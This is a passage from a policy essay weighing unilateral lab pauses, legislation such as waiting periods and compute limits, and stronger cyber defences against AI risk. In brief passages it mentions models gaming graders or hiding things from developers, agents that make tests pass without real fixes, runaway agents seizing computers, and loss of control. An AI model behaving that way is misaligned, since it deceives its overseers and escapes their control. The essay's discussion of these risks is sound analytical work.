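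The two really differ if the labs do stop at the end, but a lab would then have to give up its lead just when it was worth the most. OpenAI broke its promise of compute for its alignment team, which is a reason to doubt that a lab would do this. Gan's results also cast doubt on waiting until the last moment. Gan compares 12-month pauses starting at different dates, under four sets of assumptions about how useful early and late research would be. Depending on the assumptions, the best time to start ranges from the beginning of the 18 months to just after the ninth month. Near the end, the existing systems are already dangerous to keep running, and little of the risk can still be prevented.

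In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one lab halt its frontier training, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals do not follow. Irving thinks this would be much easier than a coordinated pause, because the lab could define the terms to suit its own teams. If the attempt failed, the lab would lose some of its lead but would not go out of business.

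Anthropic's delay is a small version of this, since staff are moving from capability work to safety. It could also show how rivals respond, which theoretical models can't settle. Häggström objects to such tactical reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

### The case for laws

Research makes people safer only if labs use the results, and labs can be under strong pressure not to. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, although its chief executive, Amodei, thinks 60 to 90 days would be right. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. If a chief executive who wants a safety measure adopts less than a quarter of it, other labs are unlikely to do more by choice. A law could apply the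 full waiting period to all of them at once.

Amodei's theory of change relies partly on other companies imitating Anthropic. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread improvements that take little time or money, or ones that help with recruitment. It is less likely to spread a practice that would shorten a lab's lead by several months.

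Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to the industry. Regulations change what companies build by changing what is profitable. Karpf expects that without them, a few companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst possible outcomes. Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed his plan, so even if his concern is genuine, the company also has an interest in what the rules are.

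Supporters of research reply that nobody yet knows what a law should require. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei recalls that it was hard to design the right policies before AI's effects had appeared, so campaigners concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, which would help governments see what was coming. He adds that AI can change completely in the several years Congress can take to act. In Lawfare, Frazier criticises many bills for treating AI as "a static, uniform technology", which means their definitions may not fit future models.

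The difficulty is greatest for laws that limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule would cap the chance of catastrophe, for example at 1% per month for each company, with independent experts estimating the risk. American aviation rules similarly allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aircraft engineers can estimate that chance by testing parts and studying past failures, but METR did not attempt a numerical estimate in its report on the risks inside AI labs. Labs would also press the experts for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

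Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable with today's methods, but still wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. That is reasonable, because someone has to make these decisions and the labs now make them alone. Better research would give officials evidence for a decision and give courts a way to check it.

Other laws need much less research. A government can limit how much compute a lab uses for capability research, or require it to use only older models for that work. Inspectors would have to count chips and check how old the models are, which is easier than judging whether a model is honest. Largely for this reason, Lifland prefers compute limits to rules that depend on a model's safety. Governments can also require labs to report incidents and admit outside evaluators before alignment is solved. These requirements would also help researchers, who learned of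 several incidents in 2026 only months after they happened.

If a law has to set a safety standard, it could leave the details to a public body that defines the best current practice and raises the standard as methods improve. Labs that met the standard could get some protection from lawsuits. Safety methods developed through new research would then become required without Congress having to pass another law. However, a lab might keep quiet about a safer but expensive method, since publishing it could raise the standard for every lab, including itself. Grants to researchers outside the labs would make such methods harder to hide.

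### The case for stronger defences

Stronger defences are useful even if labs ignore research and the law. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can keep powerful models from people who would misuse them for long. They also think concentrating AI in a few tightly controlled companies would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences at the points attackers target. For example, a model can't determine whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links.

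The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 fit this argument well. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, so training one company's model to refuse them would have made little difference. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they weren't new in kind. The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

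The main difficulty is repairing software flaws quickly enough. People recorded more than 100,000 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck mainly credits AI for finding them. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but at that rate, doubling the number of flaws doubles the number of attacks to stop.

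Project Glasswing shows how far fixing software flaws can lag behind finding them. Anthropic began the project in April, after its Mythos model turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking, and lets selected organisations use the model to secure their software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of those found by AI, and 4,866 more that had only been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the flaws were therefore marked as fixed, although some fixes may not have reached the list yet.

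Anthropic did far better with its own systems, where it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It had money, staff and its own models, while small teams or volunteers maintain much of the software everyone depends on. For this kind of danger, paying people to repair and install software could easily do more good in the next year than another research project.

Good security practice may not be enough for long. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had no deliberately planted weaknesses, but nobody was defending it, and a set-up mistake gave the models some extra access. A real company could defend itself better, but it would have to keep improving as fast as its attackers.

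Defenders also have to guess what AI will be able to do next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that American security agencies and eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, are urging everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which even a quantum computer should be unable to break. Mowshowitz expects AI to crack other things that nobody thought to protect. Replacing encryption across the world's computers is slow, and a surprise of this kind leaves little time for it.

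Resilience works best against misuse and against agents that attack outside systems. Hugging Face, for instance, caught the July intrusion before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Patched software would also give a runaway group of agents fewer computers to take over. Pandemic defences would help whether an engineered virus came from a terrorist or an AI system, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, far longer than installing a software update.

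Defences help much less with failures inside the labs. A hospital with excellent security can't tell whether a model has learned to please its grader or is hiding something from its developers. If people lost control of a system that was better than they were at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could look for a gap in their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a system is unlikely to appear suddenly, and that people can keep limiting what AI is allowed to do. Putting resilience first therefore makes most sense to people who share their forecast. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years would want much of the money spent on preventing the loss of control.

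The defences are coming to depend on AI. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones, and human programmers can't fix thousands of software flaws on their own. But a maintainer who lets an agent patch 5,000 flaws needs to know that the agent fixed them and didn't just make the tests pass, and checking this is a problem for safety research.
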